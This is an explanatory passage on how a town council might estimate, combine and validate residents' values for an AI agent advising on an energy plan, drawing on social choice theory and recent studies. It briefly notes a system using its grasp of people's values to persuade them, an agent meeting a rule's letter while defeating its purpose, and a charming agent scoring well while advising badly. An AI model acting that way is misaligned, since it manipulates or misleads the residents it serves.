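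Other ways to compromise fall outside this scale. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compared adding up the benefits to each group with multiplying them (the Nash product). Suppose one energy plan is worth 9 to one half of the town and 1 to the other, and a second plan is worth 5 and 4. The first plan has the larger sum (10 against 9), but the second has a much larger product (20 against 9), because multiplying penalises a plan that leaves one side with almost nothing. People in the experiments strongly preferred the compromises with the larger product. A council that wants residents to accept its decision has reason to care about this result, though it doesn't prove that the product is fairer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* likewise argues that even someone who accepts adding up utilities as the ideal may often do better with another rule in practice.

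### When majorities go in a circle

A council could avoid distances altogether and let the majority decide between each pair of values. Suppose the town's 10,000 residents hold three rankings.

| Residents | Most important | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 | Low cost | Landscape | Control over one's home |
| 3,300 | Landscape | Control over one's home | Low cost |
| 3,300 | Control over one's home | Low cost | Landscape |

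Low cost beats landscape by 6,700 votes to 3,300, and landscape beats control by the same margin. But control beats low cost by 6,600 to 3,400, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though no resident's do. If the council votes on two values and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that this isn't just a defect of majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, whatever rankings people hold. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

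- The collective ranking is complete and never goes in a circle.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The theorem implies that a rule must give up at least one condition, and the third is the usual candidate. It doesn't show that a group can't have values or that every way of combining them is arbitrary, though it is sometimes taken to mean this. The *Kemeny rule*, which Abia and colleagues mention as an option for value rankings, chooses the ranking that differs from residents' own rankings on the fewest pairs of values, counted across all residents. In the example, it ranks low cost first, landscape second and control third, because this order overrules only the smallest of the three majorities.

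Ranking values by their average position also gives up the third condition. Suppose three residents rank low cost first, landscape second and control third, and two rank landscape first, control second and low cost third. Landscape comes first with an average position of 1.6, against 1.8 for low cost. If the two residents then move control to the bottom, low cost improves to 1.4 and wins, although nobody has changed how they rank cost against landscape. Adding a value to the list or merging two can have the same effect, which is another reason to choose the list carefully.

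Cycles also arise only under certain patterns of disagreement. If the options lie on a line, such as building from zero to ten turbines, and each resident likes a number less the further it is from her favourite, majorities among an odd number of voters can't form a cycle. But values are less likely than turbine numbers to fall on a single line.

Weights offer another way to avoid Arrow's theorem, which covers only rankings. The council can average everyone's weights and will always get a consistent order. Abia and colleagues point to Amartya Sen's work, which extended Arrow's framework to numerical measures that allow comparisons between people. But somebody has to justify those comparisons. For instance, making each resident's weights add up to 1 assumes that all residents care the same amount in total.

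### Sharing a value and judging differently

Two people can give a value the same weight and still want opposite things. In an example from Abia and colleagues, two people both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership for self-defence and the other wants strict gun control. A value system that combines theirs would also rank security first, but it might define security in a way that matches neither person's view.

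The town has the same problem with the two residents who had identical weights but scored the wind farm at 0.41 and 0.90 because only one of them liked the look of turbines. If the agent averages their landscape judgements, the wind farm scores 0.655, barely ahead of the 0.64 that both give the rooftop panels. These scores are so close that the residents appear indifferent, although one clearly prefers the wind farm and the other the panels.

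Abia and colleagues suggest combining people's judgements only when the judgements differ slightly. They also propose choosing the group value system whose decisions are closest to the ones individuals would make, instead of the one whose weights are closest to theirs. This seems a better target, because residents have to live with the decision and may never see the weights. But it is harder to compute, and it works only for decisions the council has thought of in advance.

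### Several agreements instead of one

The council could also keep a separate value system for each camp of residents. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, describe a method in which the groups form by themselves. Each person has an agent that knows her weights and judgements, and a *confidence bound* that limits how far she is willing to move. The agents then go through these steps:

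1. Two agents form a link if both their weights and their judgements are closer together than the smaller of their bounds.
2. Each agent moves a little towards the agents it is linked to, while a second force pulls it back towards its owner's original position.
3. The agents check their links again, drop those that are now too long and add new ones.
4. They repeat this until the agents in each connected group agree on one value system.

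The number of groups doesn't have to be chosen in advance, and the result depends on the bounds. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues gave everyone the same bound, based on the distances between all pairs of participants, instead of asking people how far they would compromise. The table shows how many groups formed among 876 participants in the Dutch consultation and 36 countries in the European Values Study.

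| Bound, compared with the distances between pairs | Dutch consultation | European Values Study |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 45 groups | 11 groups |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | not tested |

One of the two European groups, mainly Eastern countries together with Italy and Portugal, leaned towards religiosity, while the other, mainly Western countries, leaned towards permissiveness. The paper states that the religious group viewed divorce and same-sex parents more favourably, but the figures for individual countries suggest the opposite, so the labels are probably reversed.

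In the Dutch data, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the version with eight groups. These groups had very different priorities. For example, becoming a major energy supplier came first in one group and last in another. The paper doesn't give the size of each group, so readers can't tell whether either of these two is large or small. With the tightest bound, most of the 45 groups were small, and many had only one member.

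#### How much better the groups fit

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that several agreements suit individuals substantially better than the single agreement that Lera-Leri's rule produces. Some improvement is inevitable, because smaller groups can fit their members more closely, and a group of one fits perfectly. They also measured fit with the formula that their method maximises and Lera-Leri's doesn't. A fairer test would use a measure that neither method was designed for, such as how often people would choose the option that their group's value system ranks highest.

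The formula itself has a surprising effect. A person's loss from a group's weights is

Σⱼ ((*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢⱼ) / (1 − *x*ᵢⱼ))²,

where *x*ᵢⱼ is the weight she gives value *j* and *x*ⱼ is the group's. The division is meant to make people more sensitive about the values they care about most. But it also gives people with extreme weights far more influence. Suppose three residents divide their weight between landscape and low cost, giving landscape 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. If their bounds are wide enough to put them in one group, the group's weight for landscape is 0.71, higher than Lera-Leri's rule gives for any *p*. If the third resident claims 0.95, it jumps to 0.89. Tighter bounds limit the damage by keeping people with such different weights apart, but the method still rewards exaggeration within a group.

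The bounds also protect people less than they seem to, because agents check links by comparing their current positions rather than their original ones. A chain of people who each resemble the next could therefore draw someone further from her original position than her bound allows. A final check against everyone's starting point would catch this.

One attraction of a decentralised method is privacy, since people share their values only with similar people and not with a central server. The experiments didn't test this, because every agent could reach every other agent in each round.

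#### Learning the groups from choices

The method of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues starts from estimates of each person's value system. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* instead learns the groups and their value systems together from people's choices between pairs of options. People also say which option in each pair better serves each value, and the software uses these answers to learn one shared meaning for each value.

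Two measures help decide how many groups to use. *Representativeness* is the share of a person's choices that her group's value system predicts correctly, averaged over everyone. It tends to rise with the number of groups. *Conciseness* is how often the value systems of the two most similar groups would choose differently. Suppose one value system predicts 70 per cent of residents' choices. Two systems predict 85 per cent and disagree on 30 of 100 comparisons. Adding a third raises the share predicted to 86 per cent, but the third disagrees with one of the others on only 4 comparisons. The council would learn little from the third group and could leave it out.

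The study applied the method to real data on how people choose train routes, and examined whether the clusters reflected the purpose of a trip, such as shopping or business. The same person may travel for business on Monday and go shopping on Saturday, so clusters like these can describe situations rather than kinds of people.

A 2026 extension, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, covers decisions that unfold over many steps. It also learns a way of behaving for each group, so an agent can act on a group's priorities as well as describe them. It assumes that people nearly agree on what the values mean, and cites medicine as a field where they do. That assumption makes groups easier to compare, but the software would put the two residents who disagree about the beauty of turbines in different groups, because it would wrongly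 attribute their disagreement to the weight they give landscape. The decentralised method at least allows their judgements of the turbines to differ.

### When everyone has to live with one decision

Separate agreements are useful when different people can have different outcomes. An agent that controls home heating can follow one value system in thrifty households and another in households that put cutting emissions first. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different policies in different areas, if most people in an area belong to the same group. They also mention aiming election campaigns at each group, but many residents would regard that as a misuse of what they said in a consultation.

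But the town will either build the wind farm or not, so the council still has to combine the eight agreements and decide again how much each should count. If every group counts equally, a group of one has as much influence as a group of 500. If groups instead count in proportion to their size, and each group's weights are the average of its members' weights, then averaging across groups gives the same result as averaging all the residents at once, and forming groups makes no difference to the shared decision.

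The groups can still improve the decision by showing the council who would lose from it. An average landscape weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone cares moderately, or that half the town cares a great deal and half hardly at all. In the first case, a plan that harms the landscape slightly may suit nearly everyone. In the second, the council might do better to build the turbines where few of the landscape's defenders live, or to spend part of the income on something they want. If several decisions are coming up, the council could also make sure that the same group doesn't lose every time.

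The council therefore needs a single rule for the decisions that everyone must share, and should keep the separate value systems for everything else. It should choose the rule before it sees which plan would win. Then, as with the list of people to include, it should check whether the main alternative rules give the same result. If each rule puts a different value first, the residents' values don't determine the decision, and the council should admit that it made the final choice itself.

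## Checking the estimates before an agent acts on them

The council now has a ranking for each participant and a rule for combining them. Somebody should check that both are right before an agent uses either. Liscio and colleagues distinguish *verification*, which tests whether the software works as intended, from *validation*, which tests whether it satisfies the people it serves. Software can pass the first test and fail the second, for example by adding up a resident's points correctly but giving her a ranking she rejects.

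The council should run the five checks below in order, because an early failure makes the later results hard to interpret.

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Do people repeat their answers? | A resident picks the wind farm on Monday and the panels on Thursday, though nothing has changed |
| Does the estimate predict choices that played no part in making it? | It does no better than guessing what most residents would choose |
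| Do people recognise themselves in it? | Residents can't tell their own ranking from a stranger's |
| Is the error larger for some groups? | Good overall accuracy hides poor accuracy for the wind farm's neighbours |
| Does the agent act as people would accept? | It follows the ranking, and residents object to what it does |

### Asking the same question twice

Most surveys about moral choices ask each person each question only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether that is enough by asking people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in five features, such as the years of life they would gain and their time on the waiting list. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared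 twice in every session, in a different layout each time to make the repeats harder to notice. The results cover the 52 of 82 recruits who gave at least 300 answers.

Three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer, and participants gave it about 99 per cent of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they gave the answer they chose more often only 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants answered all six pairs consistently. Haste doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (for one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1). They changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

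In a follow-up study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people completed at least three sessions of the same kind. They changed 6 to 20 per cent of their answers on average, depending on the pair. About a thousand others started but failed an attention check or completed too few sessions. The 404 were probably more conscientious than most people, so a town's residents might be less consistent.

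Both studies measure stability as the share of a person's answers that match their more frequent choice. This overstates the stability of people who answered only a few times. Someone who chose six answers by coin toss would score about 66 per cent on average.

The council should repeat its hard questions, since nearly everybody will answer the easy ones the same way twice. Hard questions also matter most to the estimate. In the earlier example, two close choices placed a resident's weight for low cost between 50 and 56 per cent, and a slip in either would have put it outside that range. However, repetition can't detect a resident who exaggerates in the same way each time, because their answers will be consistent.

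### The highest accuracy a model can reach

Suppose a resident has a stable preference between two plans but misreports it 10 per cent of the time, at random. Two of her answers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

So she repeats her answer 82 per cent of the time. Even a model that identifies her preferences perfectly will match only 90 per cent of her answers, and no model can do better, because random slips are unpredictable. A model that is right about her preferences in 80 per cent of cases will match 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent, of her answers, so the match rate understates its accuracy.

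The council can't observe the rate of slips directly, but it can calculate it from the repeated answers. If two answers agree with probability *a*, the rate is

*e* = (1 − √(2*a* − 1)) / 2.

If residents repeat their answers 82 per cent of the time, the error rate per answer is 10 per cent, and if they repeat them 90 per cent of the time, it is about 5 per cent. If a supplier claims to predict the answers with 96 per cent accuracy in the first case, the test answers have probably leaked into the training data.

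The calculation assumes that people answer inconsistently because of random slips, which are equally likely on every question, and not because they change their minds. The kidney studies suggest that slips are much more common on hard questions, so the council should work out separate ceilings for hard and easy ones.

### Predicting new choices

To test an estimate, the council can set aside a fifth of each resident's choices, estimate her priorities from the rest, and count how many of the set-aside choices those priorities predict correctly. The council should compare the result with the ceiling and with a simple guess. If 70 per cent of residents prefer the panels to the wind farm, guessing "panels" for everyone is right 70 per cent of the time, so an estimate that is right 72 per cent of the time provides very little information about individuals.

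Some of the remaining error comes from the form of the model. The formula at the start of this reference multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, and many studies of moral choices use a similar formula. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation to find out whether people reason this way. Participants said which features of a patient should matter, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their reasons.

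Half of them used thresholds or otherwise changed a feature's scale before weighing it. One treated having one child the same as having two, because a child's loss of a parent is an enormous harm in either case. Another compared the years of life each patient would gain and considered dependents only if those years were close. Two counted dependents only when the children, or the patient, were young. A weighted sum can't represent any of this properly, since it gives each additional child the same importance regardless of the patient's other features.

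The same mistake could easily happen in the town. Suppose a resident would pay 100 euros a year to have no turbine in view, but once she can see one, she doesn't care whether there are three or five. Software that only has data on her choices between none and five will infer that she would pay 20 euros to avoid each turbine. It will predict that she would pay 40 euros to go from five turbines to three, when she would pay nothing, and 20 euros to go from one to none, when she would pay 100.

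Each person made only three choices, so the interviews don't show how often a weighted sum would predict the wrong one. Many participants said that weighing features described their reasoning best, although they couldn't give exact weights. Four changed their minds about a feature while explaining themselves. One had dismissed a patient's future working hours as irrelevant but then used them as a sign of quality of life. Keswani and colleagues recommend combining surveys with short interviews. The council could interview a few of the residents whose choices its model mispredicted, since their explanations are the most likely to reveal a threshold or a value the model leaves out.

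### Whether people recognise themselves

Two evaluators in the energy study often disagreed about what a resident valued, so it makes sense to ask the resident. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people chatted with an AI companion called Day for a month. A language model then estimated their values from the conversations. Its estimates correlated at about 0.58 with participants' own answers to a 57-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. That is within the range of correlations between two different questionnaires, though some of the correlation may arise because most people rank values in a similar order.

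Participants also rated four sets of answers to dilemmas without knowing where each came from. In each set, the AI had tried to answer as the participant would, based on the conversations, the questionnaire, a deliberately inverted set of values or a random set. Answers based on the conversations were 77 per cent aligned on personalised questions, compared with 25 per cent for the inverted values. This is stronger evidence than participants simply agreeing that a description fits them, because they also had wrong answers to reject.

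Five of the 20 participants preferred the model's portrait to the one from their own questionnaire. One realised that she had misread some of the questions, and another said she always picked answers near the middle, which she attributed to Korean habits. In these cases the model may have corrected a real error. But other participants found its written explanations so persuasive that they immediately revised their view of themselves, and several noticed themselves doing so. Yun and colleagues warn that a system could use its understanding of people's values to persuade them.

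The council should therefore hold back the explanations at first. It could show each resident two unlabelled rankings, the one estimated for her and one that would favour a different plan, and ask which fits her better. If only about half choose their own, the estimates have failed. After choosing, residents can read the explanations and correct any mistakes.

### Larger errors for some groups

Suppose the estimates predict 85 per cent of the town's choices. They could be right only 60 per cent of the time for the 200 neighbours of the wind farm and 85.5 per cent for the other 9,800 residents, because the neighbours are too few to affect the total much. The council therefore needs to test the estimates separately on the neighbours, and to include more of them than a random sample of the town would.

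Keswani and colleagues divided 404 participants by how stable each person's answers were and by how much the model that best fitted that person changed between sessions. When they trained a separate neural network for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. Some of this gap follows from how the groups were defined, because inconsistent people are harder to predict. The researchers didn't report whether the error differed by age, income or education, which a council would need to know.

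Asking the neighbours the same questions again helps to explain a gap like this. Suppose the model predicts 70 per cent of their choices. If they repeat their answers 82 per cent of the time, the best possible model would predict about 90 per cent, so most of the error comes from the model. If they repeat their answers only 63 per cent of the time, the ceiling is about 75 per cent and most of the error comes from the answers. The council would then do better to give the neighbours more time and information than to buy better software.

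It should also check whether the errors mostly point the same way, because such errors won't cancel out when the council combines the rankings.

### From a value to a rule

Even when an estimate is correct, somebody has to turn the values into rules before an agent can act on them, and what the values mean can change in the process. McKinlay and colleagues note that hundreds of AI guidelines describe values in vague language, so developers have to interpret them and may do so inconsistently.

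Many residents in the example care about having control over their homes. The council turns this value into the rule "No plan may require a household to join the heating network." The agent then recommends a plan under which joining is voluntary, but any household that stays out pays 3,000 euros a year to keep a gas connection. The plan obeys the rule, although most households would have no real choice. The rule also doesn't give tenants control, because their landlords decide for them.

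The value lost part of its meaning at each step. Residents wanted a say over their homes, but the rule covers only legal compulsion and treats the household as a single decision-maker. The agent then checked whether a plan contained a requirement, which is easier than checking whether people could afford to refuse. Auditors who only compared the agent's advice with the rule would find nothing wrong.

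People may also have meant different things by the same value. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset on people's preferences about chatbots, and found that many people supported truthfulness but disagreed about what makes something true. In the orchard game that Blair and colleagues used to study respect, two participants shared, on average, only about 36 per cent of the features that either used to judge respect.

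In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) propose ways to detect mismatches between norms and values. They distinguish norms that conflict with a person's values, norms that have outlived their purpose, and norms that exist on paper but are ignored by most people. They point out that measuring compliance isn't enough, because people may obey a norm out of fear. A single violation may be noise, but repeated violations and complaints suggest a problem with the norm.

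The paper by Ajmeri and colleagues is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It proposes two remedies that a council should treat very differently. An organisation can revise its norms, or its members can reflect on their values and perhaps change them. The researchers reasonably warn that if only the norms ever change, an organisation may keep revising them to meet short-lived demands. But they also discuss influencing members' values. A council that used its agent to make residents more comfortable with its rules would be manipulating the people it is supposed to listen to.

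One safeguard is to record the value alongside the rule, with some cases that residents have judged. The council could ask residents about the 3,000-euro gas connection before it adopts the rule. If most of them call it compulsion, the rule needs a limit on how much refusing can cost.

### Judging the agent by what it does

The last check is to give the agent new cases and ask residents whether they accept its decisions. Training an agent on people's principles doesn't replace this check, because the agent may not follow them. Huang and colleagues, for example, never measured whether the model they trained on a constitution drawn from public input followed that constitution.

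Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people in Britain and the United States judge AI advisers built from their own values. Participants filled in Schwartz's 21-portrait questionnaire, then read three advisers' replies to each of eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. One adviser recommended the option that fit the participant's values and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option but gave reasons based on the opposing value. The third gave reasons based on the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

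Participants chose to ask the third adviser most often, in 40 per cent of cases, about 8 percentage points more than the adviser that matched them on both counts. They may have wanted to hear how their values could support a different conclusion. Park and colleagues may also have misjudged which option participants favoured, because they inferred it from a questionnaire about general values rather than from the participants' own decisions.

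The preference weakened when participants considered giving the advisers new tasks. They also became more reluctant to use any adviser, refusing all three in 12 per cent of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, but in 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so refusals might be more or less common in real life. Still, residents who are happy for an agent to advise the council haven't agreed to let it approve building permits. In the kidney interviews, 13 of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight.

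The council should therefore test the agent in the role it will actually have, and show residents its reasons as well as its decisions. Questionnaires may eventually help. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tested items for measuring whether users see a system as aligned with their values. The test involved 601 people and six scenarios, including one in which a care robot enforces health goals against its user's will. But such a scale measures what people perceive, so a charming agent could score well while giving bad advice.

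### When words and conduct conflict

A resident may say that cutting emissions matters most to her and still heat her house with gas. Ajmeri and colleagues give the similar example of someone who gets vaccinated despite objecting to it on religious principle. That person may have given in to pressure, or may care more about protecting a relative than about the principle. The choice shows how the person ranks those values only in the second case.

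What a person says should outweigh what she does when she had no real alternative or didn't understand the consequences. If the resident rents her home, her gas boiler reflects her landlord's choice. She may also be willing to pay for clean heating only if her neighbours do too, which is consistent with wanting the town to require it. Her conduct should count for more when she has repeatedly had a free and informed choice and can say what she says without giving anything up. If she owns the house, has savings and has turned down a subsidised heat pump three times, the council has good reason to doubt that cutting emissions is her top priority.

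How much weight to give past behavior depends on what the estimate is for. To forecast how many households will join a heating network, a council should rely mainly on what people have done. An agent acting on someone's behalf should give more weight to what she endorses after seeing that her behavior conflicts with her stated values. If a smoker tells her shopping agent to stop buying cigarettes, her past purchases are no reason to overrule her. When nobody can ask the person, the agent should prefer an action she can later reverse.

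### When to stop and when to ask again

Liscio and colleagues compare deciding when to stop collecting data with reaching *saturation* in interview research, the point at which further interviews add nothing new. They suggest considering whether the results have levelled off, whether stakeholders have validated each step, and how much time and effort stakeholders have to put in. The council should express these criteria as numbers before it starts collecting data, so that nobody can stop as soon as a favoured plan is ahead.

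The council could stop looking for new values once 300 randomly chosen comments in a row have added none to the list. If one comment in 100 mentions a particular concern, the chance of missing it in all 300 is about 5 per cent. If only 6 of the town's 3,000 comments mention it, the chance is about 55 per cent, so the council still has to seek out small groups separately.

For the rankings, the agent could stop questioning residents when no plausible remaining error would change the decision. If the same plan wins whether low cost has a weight of 50 or 56 per cent, a more precise figure is not worth another evening of residents' time. A stable result may still be wrong, because more answers to a badly worded question would repeat its bias. The estimates should also have passed the five checks before the agent stops.

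The estimates will then start to go out of date. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, models of the least stable participants generally became less accurate as participants answered more questions after the models were trained. The study lasted up to two weeks, so a council can't use it to decide how often to repeat a survey over 20 years.

Some apparent changes are only noise. If 10 per cent of answers are random slips, 18 per cent of residents will give a different answer the second time even if nobody has changed their mind. But the town's total should hardly move. If 60 per cent truly prefer the panels, both surveys will show about 58 per cent. With 1,000 residents in each survey, a fall from 58 to 50 per cent would be too large to explain by chance.

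The order of a person's answers can help explain why they vary. Someone who chooses the panels three times and then the wind farm three times has the same stability score as someone who alternates between them, but only the first pattern suggests a change of mind. Even when a change lasts, the reason for it can be unclear. Many of the more consistent participants in the kidney study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, either because they had worked out what mattered or because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, so the council has to ask people why they changed.

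A sensible routine is to ask a random sample a few of the old questions every year or two, and repeat the full consultation if the totals shift. Some events should also trigger a new consultation straight away, such as a jump in gas prices, the first turbines going up, or the council giving the agent a new kind of task.

### Consent and objection

Liscio and colleagues argue that people must consent to having their values inferred and must have a way to dispute the results. Agreeing to take part in a consultation isn't enough. Some of Yun and colleagues' participants felt exposed when they saw what Day had worked out about them. One said Day had seemed like a person but had been "taking notes" in the background.

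The council should therefore ask separately for permission to use a resident's comments in the town's totals, to estimate her personal ranking, and to let an agent act on that ranking. She should be able to accept the first and refuse the others. The request should name the decision, and the council should ask again before using her ranking for anything else. She should also be able to withdraw her permission later and have the council delete her ranking.

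An objection channel needs a person with the authority to change something. A resident should be able to see her comments, the labels on them and the resulting ranking, and say which of them is wrong. The council should reply by a fixed date and give its reasons. The agent should not do anything that would be hard to undo, such as cancelling her gas contract, until someone has dealt with her objection.

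People who never took part, including tenants and residents of the village across the boundary, also need access to the channel for objections. They have no ranking to correct, because the council never made one for them, but they can report how the agent's advice would affect them. The council should publish how many objections it received, what they were about and what it changed. A low number is reassuring only if people know the channel exists, so the council should also phone a random sample of residents and ask whether they had wanted to object.
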